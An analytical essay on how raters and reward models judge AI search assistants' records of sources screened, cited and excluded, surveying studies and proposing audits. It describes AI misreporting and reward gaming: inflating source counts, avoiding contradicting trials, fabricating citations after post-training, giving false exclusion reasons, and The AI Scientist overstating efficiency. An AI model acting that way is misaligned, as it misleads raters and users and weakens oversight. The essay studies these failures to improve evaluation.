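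People asked to judge an answer may still check few of its references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with less accurate references. The sample was very small, and paid raters told to open sources would presumably open more of them.

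### Does a larger number of citations win votes?

With the general public, the record seems only to make an answer look thorough. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 from people who put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants and picked the better answer. They then estimated how features of an answer were related to winning. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, where a positive figure means that more of the feature went with more votes.

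They also used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. Voters rewarded citations that supported the claim about as much as irrelevant ones (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and assistants that cite more may also write better answers. Reasoning models did best overall while citing fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, so citing many sources isn't the only way to do well.

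*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one whose citations were more evenly spread over different papers was 1.8 points more likely. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, both effects had the same direction, and answers whose inline citations didn't match the reference list were about 10 points less likely to win.

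The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of citation count with diversity held constant, so part of the penalty probably fell on answers that cited the same few papers repeatedly. An answer that cited ten papers once each would still score well on diversity. But the penalty for mismatched references suggests that experts with sources at hand notice things the public misses.

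Some raters are language models, which developers use because they are cheaper than experts. Hou and colleagues ran four such judges on the same comparisons without access to the papers. The judges also preferred diverse citations but disagreed about the number of citations. One trained specifically to score answers penalised extra citations heavily (12.8 points), while two had no clear preference.

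Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered an answer's score by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4. A judge that can't open pages would have the same trouble with a list of excluded sources, because it could notice an odd title but couldn't tell whether the page deserved exclusion.

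### The labour illusion

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) showed that people value a service more when they see it working. In one of their five experiments, 118 people tried two simulated travel websites that returned identical flights, one instantly and the other after 30 or 60 seconds. When the slow site showed which airlines it was searching, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

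Another experiment came close to testing a flow record. A flight-search site searched either three sources, with 15 results, or 36 sources, with 433 results, and the best flight was the same in both cases. The amount searched had no significant effect on how much people valued the service, but showing them the search raised their rating from 4.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale. The display raised ratings more with 36 sources (4.47 to 5.16) than with three (4.43 to 4.65). That difference could be chance, but with only 116 participants across four groups, the experiment can't show that the number of sources doesn't matter.

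An AI answer usually arrives with its record already complete. In a third experiment, some participants read a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait, while others watched a running display of the search. Those who read the list believed the site had searched more sources (53 on average, against 28) but valued it less (4.49 against 5.13). They still valued it more than people who saw only a progress bar during the same wait (3.82), though the list made no clear difference when results came instantly. A finished table of counts is more like the list than the running display, so it might be less persuasive than watching an assistant search.

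The display can also lower ratings. On a simulated dating site, 280 people rated the service after it found them a match. When the match had an unattractive photo, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds rated it lower (2.47) than people who got the same match instantly (3.24). Raters who can see that an answer is bad may likewise rate it even lower if the record shows a long search. The record is more likely to mislead raters when they can't judge an answer's quality. Buell and Norton cite earlier research in which customers relied on how long a service took when its outcome was hard to evaluate.

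### Do displays of an AI's work improve judgement?

In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking", participants commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that answers that appeared all at once did worse than those that unfolded on screen, but that longer waits brought no detectable gain. The estimated effect of doubling the wait was between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Unfolding text may have suggested effort, or it may have been easier to read, and the results fit either explanation.

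People tend to agree with an AI more often when they see its reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants used AI advice to make decisions, and they had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its advice, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when the reasoning was extensive. The AI lacked the same fact in all three cases, so the extra agreement had little to do with its reliability.

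Showing a model's reasoning seems to make people worse at rejecting wrong answers, which is a rater's job. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which people who couldn't verify a solution were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than if they saw the answer alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) apparently describes the same study, which assigned each participant to one of five displays and gave them eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

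Displays that tie evidence to claims may work differently. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about scholarly papers to its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, a medium-sized effect (0.44 standard deviations). But they relied on the AI's answers about as much with either interface, though the group was small.

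*Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers in which one was objectively better, and found that they didn't always trust the better one more.

The flow record combines both kinds of display. Its totals show effort, like the travel site's running tally, and its list of excluded sources gives raters something to check, like PaperTrail's evidence. Current tools seem to lean towards showing effort. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) reports that most commercial research assistants show some of their process, usually in a simplified and incomplete form, and that its participants found it hard to spot problems from these displays.

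### What training on ratings could do to the counts

To train an assistant, developers often have raters compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer the raters prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant learns whatever earns a high score, including things the developers never meant to reward.

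Suppose two answers are equally good, but one comes with "412 sources screened" and the other with "46 sources screened", and raters choose the first 55% of the time. No single rater would look badly fooled, but the reward model could learn to slightly favor larger counts, and training would then push every answer toward reporting them.

The assistant could honestly raise the number of results screened with little extra work. With a cut-off of 20 results per search, 25 loosely worded searches return 500 results, and removing 88 duplicates leaves 412 screened. Most of the additional results would be pages the assistant was never going to open. If the model writes its own record, it could also report a bigger number, and models already miscount even when nobody rewards them for it.

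Training could also change which sources the assistant opens. A rater might mark an answer down if its record honestly listed three trials that the assistant read and left out because they contradicted the other sources. An assistant that avoided opening those trials would have no such exclusions to list. Nobody seems to have observed this effect, but it follows from rewarding records for how they look.

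The pressure would depend on whether raters respond to the size of the count or only to its presence. Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five, and Buell and Norton found none between three sites and 36. But each participant in those studies saw only one version, and someone who sees "46 sources screened" can't tell whether that is a lot without another count, such as "412", to compare it with. In Miroyan and colleagues' study, voters compared two answers side by side, and answers with more citations tended to get more votes. Reward models usually learn from comparisons like these, so the size of the count could matter most in training.

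The closest practical test of this looked at invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. On 900 questions in law, science and medicine, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after post-training. Asking explicitly for citations raised the rate from about 35% to 75% among post-trained models, but barely changed it on average among models without post-training.

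Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that looked only at surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format and author names looked plausible. It preferred the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared (51.6%, with most pairs tied), so the scoring model was rewarding the number of citations.

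This result doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication. Models may have learned to follow instructions to cite, as they learned to follow other instructions, and Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training. The scores also came from a model, not from a record of human votes. The result does show that a scorer that counts sources without opening them would favour models that invent more sources. A count of screened sources would be even easier to inflate, since a rater can at least look up a citation.

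### Ways to limit the inflation

The obvious way to prevent inflated counts is to have software compute them from the search log. The assistant then couldn't report 412 screened sources when it screened 46, but it could still run 25 pointless searches. Nobody seems to have tested whether software counts reduce inflation under training.

Developers could also hide the totals from raters and show them only the sources worth checking, such as pages the assistant opened but didn't cite. Auditors could still see the totals. Developers would also have to hide the totals from the reward model, which could otherwise learn to favour large counts that happen to accompany good answers. Raters would no longer notice when an assistant had found only three sources, but software could flag searches that found unusually few.

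This is also untested for flow records, but it would be easy to test. *Trust Me on This* used a two-stage design to measure how explanations changed people's trust in an answer. Raters could similarly judge answers without the record and then with it, and researchers could check whether their judgments moved towards the better answer or just towards the one with bigger numbers in its record.

If raters have already rewarded the wrong thing, developers can try to correct the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six features that might raise an answer's score by making it look more complete or credible without improving it, and used them to create corrective training data. Retraining on this data made three reward models less sensitive to superficial cues. The same method could presumably make reward models less sensitive to source counts, but a developer would first have to notice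 the problem.

The most ambitious proposal is to reward the assistant for excluding sources correctly. A person, or a model that can open pages, would audit a random sample of the excluded sources and lower the reward for each one that belonged in the answer.

Checking exclusions at random would encourage padding. If the assistant adds 300 irrelevant pages to a list of 300 exclusions that contains 15 mistakes, the share of mistakes falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance that 20 checks find at least one falls from 64% to 40%. The auditor should therefore sample mainly from pages the assistant opened and from the top few results of each search, where padding has less effect.

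Developers have tested a similar check on the sources an answer uses. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) describes a 2022 system whose training reward was a separate model's judgement of whether each quoted passage supported its claim. It also cites evidence that a weaker supervisor can still improve a model if its feedback points in the right direction, so the checker wouldn't have to be perfect. No one seems to have tried this with excluded sources, which are harder to judge. A checker can compare a quotation with a claim, but deciding whether a dropped trial mattered requires knowing what the answer should have covered.

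An automated auditor would also need regular checks by people. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to decide whether about 32,000 citations were real. The model judged 37% of the first 16,500 to be fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of material had hardly changed. On 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the model's weighted accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real. The model's most common mistake was to call real citations fake. An auditor that drifted like this would penalize an assistant for correct exclusions in one month and not in another, even if the assistant's record had not changed.

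## What can a correct record not reveal?

Even if software logs every search result and every number in the record is true, a rater could still misjudge the evidence. The counts describe what happened to the sources the assistant found. They don't cover the sources it never found, what any source concluded, or how the model arrived at its answer.

### Sources the search never found

A correct record leaves out any trial that no search returned, so the vitamin D record would look the same whether the searches missed two relevant trials or two hundred.

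Recall is the share of all relevant sources that a search found. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* explains that reviewers who stop screening early can't calculate recall because they don't know how many relevant records they haven't screened. The problem is harder for an AI assistant, which couldn't count the relevant pages its searches missed even if it screened every result.

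Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them and putting them back. Then they catch a second batch and count the tags. If few of the second batch have tags, the lake must hold many more fish than the first catch.

Two searches can stand in for the two catches. Suppose one search finds 30 relevant sources and another finds 25, and 15 sources turn up in both. The first search therefore caught 15 of the other's 25, or 60%. If it caught 60% of everything, its 30 sources are 60% of the total, so the total is about 50:

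total ≈ (30 × 25) / 15 = 50

Together the searches found 40 different sources (30 + 25 − 15), which leaves about ten that neither found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 40 to 60 for the total, so the searches could have missed anywhere from none to about 20.

Reviewers have used this method for decades. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) proposed it as a way to judge whether a literature search was complete. A related abstract by Airey, Spoor and colleagues, *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, describes applying it to a register of diabetes trials by comparing the results of database searches with those of searches by hand. The estimates can be reassuring. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*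 tested the method on a review of trauma care that had found 40 articles, and estimated that the review had missed three, with a range of zero to six.

The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a source found by one search is no more likely than any other source to be found by the second. A database search and a hand search are fairly close to independent, but two queries sent to the same search engine are not.

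Two queries to the same search engine can return only pages in its index, so comparing their results can't show how many relevant sources lie outside it. Suppose 50 relevant sources exist but the index holds 30 of them. One query finds 24, another finds 20, and they share 16. The capture-recapture formula estimates a total of (24 × 20) / 16 = 30, which is correct for the index. The searches found 28 sources between them, so a reader would conclude that two are missing, when 22 are.

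The other is ranking, because an engine that favours well-known pages will put the same ones near the top for both queries, which inflates the overlap. If the searches that found 30 and 25 sources had shared 24, the estimated total would be 31, the same number the two searches had already found between them.

An assistant can also raise the estimate. It usually rewords a query to find something new, and if the new wording steers away from pages it already has, the overlap shrinks. With five shared sources instead of 15, the estimate rises to 150.

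Statisticians can use more elaborate models to estimate how many articles a review missed, but the estimate depends on the model they choose. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a review of ways to stop bile-duct stents from blocking. One model estimated that the review had missed 82 articles, and another estimated 127.

For an AI answer, the most useful extra evidence would be a second search through a different company's index, with queries written by a model that hasn't seen the first set. Someone would have to judge relevance by the same standard in both lists. The second search roughly doubles the cost of searching, so it suits an evaluation of the assistant better than a check on every answer. On a well-studied medical question, a rater could instead check how many of the trials in a published systematic review the assistant found. This also identifies the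 missing trials, which the overlap method can't do.

The names of missing sources matter because those sources are unlikely to be a random sample. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites audits in which AI search engines returned a disproportionate share of news and business sources and showed a political bias linked to the names of outlets. Ten missing trials could reverse an answer about vitamin D, while ten missing news stories would hardly affect it.

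### Two answers with the same totals

Suppose two assistants each read the same 13 pages to check a claim. Seven support it, three contradict it and three are off-topic.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports assessed | 13 | 13 |
| Excluded: off-topic | 3 | 3 |
| Excluded: weak evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Reports included | 7 | 7 |
| *Direction of the "weak" pages* | *3 for* | *3 against* |
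| *Direction of the included pages* | *4 for, 3 against* | *7 for* |

A flow record contains only the first four rows, which are identical for Answers A and B. But a reader of Answer A learns that the evidence is split, while a reader of Answer B learns that every source agrees.

The on-topic pages were seven to three in favour, so A makes the disagreement look larger than it was and B shows none. Either could be right if the pages it dropped really were weak.

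Which side the dropped pages take is some evidence about which answer to doubt. If a page's weakness had nothing to do with its findings, dropping three of the ten on-topic pages at random would remove all three opposing ones, as B did, once in 120 tries, and three supporting ones, as A did, 29% of the time. Only B's exclusions therefore need an explanation, and it could be innocent. Perhaps the three opposing pages are opinion columns.

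With a decision log, a rater could find this out by opening the three pages. This would be quicker if the log had a column for what each page concluded, and if the assistant applied the same quality checklist to all ten on-topic pages, including those it kept. If B dropped the opposing pages for having no comparison group, and two of the supporting pages it cited had none either, the checklist would show the double standard.

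Filling in the checklist without knowing the findings would be better still. A second model could grade each page's description of its methods, with the results removed. It then couldn't mark a study down for its conclusion, unless it recognised the study from its training.

### Sources the answer gets wrong

A page that the answer gets backwards still counts as included.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 language models for working links, relevant pages and factual accuracy. The links mostly worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy scored lowest for every provider and fell when the models searched more deeply, while the other two scores held steady. A record that lists more pages read could therefore accompany a less accurate answer.

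*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an evaluation in which the share of cited pages that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. If an answer makes one claim from each of seven pages, and errors are independent, the chance that all seven citations are sound is about 18% at the lower rate and 65% at the higher one. Newer systems may do better, but the record would show "reports included: 7" however many of the citations were sound.

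Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, attribute misreading partly to how retrieval works. Many systems find passages by turning text into lists of numbers and looking for lists that are close together. A paper showing that vitamin D prevents falls mentions the same things as a paper showing that it doesn't, so they end up close to each other and to the claim. This explains how the wrong paper reaches the model, but it only partly explains misreading, because the model then reads the text and can often tell what the paper found.

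The remedy is to have software, not the model, copy a quotation from the page and place it beside each claim. A rater could then compare the claim with the quotation without searching the page, but would still need to check that the quotation isn't taken out of context.

### What the model already knew

A model learns a great deal about vitamin D and falls during training, from documents that nobody lists. If it uses that knowledge in an answer, the record won't show it, because those documents were never identified, screened or excluded as sources.

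*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) shows how a model can attach citations to an answer it learned in training. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model answers using retrieved passages.) In its example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, citing one document because it agrees and another only because it contains the word "Berlin". The paper calls this post-rationalisation. The first citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the document played no part in producing it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations give an answer misleading credibility, especially in law and medicine.

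Training can also affect the counts. A model that learned that vitamin D prevents falls might word its queries to match that belief, or judge pages that disagree to be less credible. The record would accurately show which pages the model dropped, but not the belief that led it to drop them.

An easy way to test whether the sources mattered is to ask the same question with the search tool turned off. If the answer changes, they did. The same answer is inconclusive, because the assistant might have known it already and still checked it against the sources.

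Editing the pages is more informative. Suppose the pages report that supplements cut falls by 12%. An evaluator changes this to 21% in every page the assistant read and reruns the last step. If the answer now gives 21%, the figure came from the pages, and if it still gives 12%, the figure came from training. Using the real figure from training instead of a corrupted one may serve the user well, but the user should know where the figure came from.

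### Pages cited but not used

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran the best recent test of whether a model's citations reflect the sources it used. They gave a model a question and five retrieved passages, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences, added them as a false lead to the end of a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again, leaving the originally cited passage in place.

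In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

| Source of questions | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the planted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0% |
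| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 2.9% |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. When a citation moves like this, a flow record built from the answer would still show one source included, but it would be a different source.

In Khan and Bhuyan's experiment, pasting four words into a passage moved about one in seven citations on Wikipedia questions. They conclude that these citations are unfaithful, but a model might have relied on the Ledger passage the first time and been distracted the second. A citation that doesn't move might still be a post-rationalisation of an answer from the model's training. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the one containing the pasted words. They haven't checked a sample by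 hand to see how often this applies.

They did improve the test by adding a control, and one variant shows why it was needed. In that variant, the researchers chose passages that the answer already cited for some other sentence, so the citation rate was 100% before they planted any words. After the planting, the model cited the passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the earlier rate for comparison.

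They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it could have missed small improvements or ones that depend on searching. But it makes sense that the training didn't help, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

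Layout can also affect which sources get cited. *CITECHOICE* (2026) formatted passages from 113 pages as either prose or a bulleted list, keeping the words and their order the same. The change produced a 6.7-point difference in its test of how AI search assigns citation credit. A flow record would not list paragraph formatting as a reason for excluding a source.

### Pages used but not cited

Conversely, a page can change the answer without being cited. The usual test is to remove one source, run the model again and see what changes.

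In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten documents and asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. The researchers then removed the documents one at a time. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, but removing each of seven of the eight uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

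There are good reasons to discount that result. It comes from a single example with a three-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Faizan and Alharthi's influence score mostly measures changes in wording, so an answer that says the same thing in other words counts as changed. The average score across the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document led the model to rewrite nearly the whole answer. A model that unstable would probably rewrite its answer after any change to its input. They didn't run the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions, because each question would have needed about 11 runs.

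In a search with several steps, a source can influence the answer without appearing in it, and removing the source can reveal that influence. Suppose an assistant opens a news story that mentions a trial by name, searches for the name, and cites the trial. The record lists the news story as "read, not cited", although the assistant wouldn't have found the trial without it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests for this by deleting one document from a list of ten search results and replaying the agent's search from that point. It repeats this for every document at every step, and reports that how useful a document looks when the search returns it doesn't predict its effect on the outcome.

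Removal tests can also miss sources that contributed to an answer. If five pages report the same trial, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all five look unused unless the evaluator removes them together. The tests also require many runs, 14 for the 13 pages in the vitamin D record and more if the model's answers vary. They are a reasonable way to study a sample of an assistant's answers, and raters could use the results to judge how much to read into "cited" and "not cited" for that assistant.

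### Reasons that were not the real ones

A reason in the decision log, such as "participants under 65", may accurately describe a page but not be why the model dropped it.

None of the studies here tested models' reasons for dropping sources, but one tested how well a model's written reasoning reflects the sources that affected its output. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used an eight-billion-parameter model that forecasts from news articles. For 354 questions, they removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and written reasoning with the originals. In 460 cases, removing an article changed the forecast probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs with the same articles, so someone reading it would have had no sign that the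 missing article mattered.

The 23% may be too high. Each forecast was an average of only three runs, so some of the 460 shifts were probably due to chance, leaving nothing for the reasoning to reflect. But the overall correlation between how much the forecast moved and how much the reasoning moved was also weak, at 0.22.

The model was much more likely to disclose the influence of articles that researchers had planted. Sarfati and colleagues had another model write one misleading article for each of 489 questions. In 81% of cases, the forecaster accepted the article's claims and cited it. In only 2.5% did it change its forecast without mentioning the article. So a model may report its main evidence fairly accurately and smaller influences much less accurately. Its reasons for excluding a page are likely to be more like the smaller influences, since by definition the answer doesn't discuss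 a dropped page.

A correct record also may not reveal whether the model chose its answer before it wrote its reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a larger forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, and made it answer at once. On 67% of the questions, this answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning, and reasoning improved accuracy by about two percentage points. This suggests that much of the written reasoning came after the choice. The model may still have used the articles, since it already had them when it answered.

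A developer who can see inside the model can also check its internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier to read that activity, and its output followed changes in the forecast (a correlation of 0.57) much better than the written reasoning did. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, the classifier got the direction of the forecast's shift right 79% of the time. A rater outside the company couldn't use this method on a commercial assistant.

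An outside evaluator who can rerun the model can test a logged reason by editing the page so that the reason no longer applies. If the logged reason is "participants under 65", the evaluator can change the participants' ages to over 70. If that was the real reason, the assistant should now be more likely to use the page. For Answer B, the evaluator could keep the methods of a page logged as "weak" and reverse its conclusion. If the assistant then cites the page, weakness wasn't the reason. Each version would need several runs, because an assistant can drop a page in one run and keep it in the next by chance.

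### Should an audit follow claims instead of sources?

Rasheed and colleagues argue that most of this effort is misdirected. A log records what an agent did, such as the queries it ran and the papers it retrieved, but a reader checking a report needs to know which passage supports which sentence. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that writes research papers. It tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its result was more accurate but used 23% more computation, and the system still reported improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but evaluators spent hours working out how the system had reached its conclusion.

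Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents build a map as they write. Each source, reasoning step and claim is a point on the map, and the links between them have labels such as "supports" or "contradicts", with a score for how strong the support is. Auditors can then measure the share of claims that trace back to sources, the share of citations that really support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the report mentions, and the time a person needs to check a claim. Rasheed and colleagues give a constructed example but haven't tested whether people check reports faster with such a map.

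A count of sources will not reveal that an answer misread a trial and reversed its result, but a link from the sentence to the passage it cites might. A rater who could have only one of the two would probably catch more errors in the typical answer with the links.

But a link starts from something in the answer, and a source that the assistant dropped supports nothing there. In Answer B, every claim traces back to a source and all seven citations support what they are attached to, so it gets full marks on the first two measures. A rater who checked every link would find nothing wrong, because the three opposing pages aren't linked to anything.

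The third measure could catch it, depending on which sources the auditor counts. The assistant read seven supporting pages and three opposing ones, and each supporting page conflicts with each opposing page, which makes 21 conflicting pairs. Answer B mentions none of them and scores zero. Answer A cites four supporting and three opposing pages, so it covers at most 12 pairs, or 57%. If the auditor had only the cited pages, B would have no conflicts to mention and would lose no marks.

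Rasheed and colleagues define the measure over all the sources the agent retrieved, so it requires a list that includes the sources that never reached the answer. A decision log provides this list. ProvenAI's proposed audit record also lists everything retrieved, along with what the answer cited, and gives each source a label that combines whether it was cited with its measured influence. Faizan and Alharthi warn that people may take such a detailed record as proof that the answer is correct.

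Even a complete map would have the same problem with reasons. Rasheed and colleagues' links can mark a source as supporting, contradicting or refining a claim, or as a prerequisite for it. They have no label for a source the agent considered and dropped. A developer could add one with a space for the reason, but the model would write that reason.
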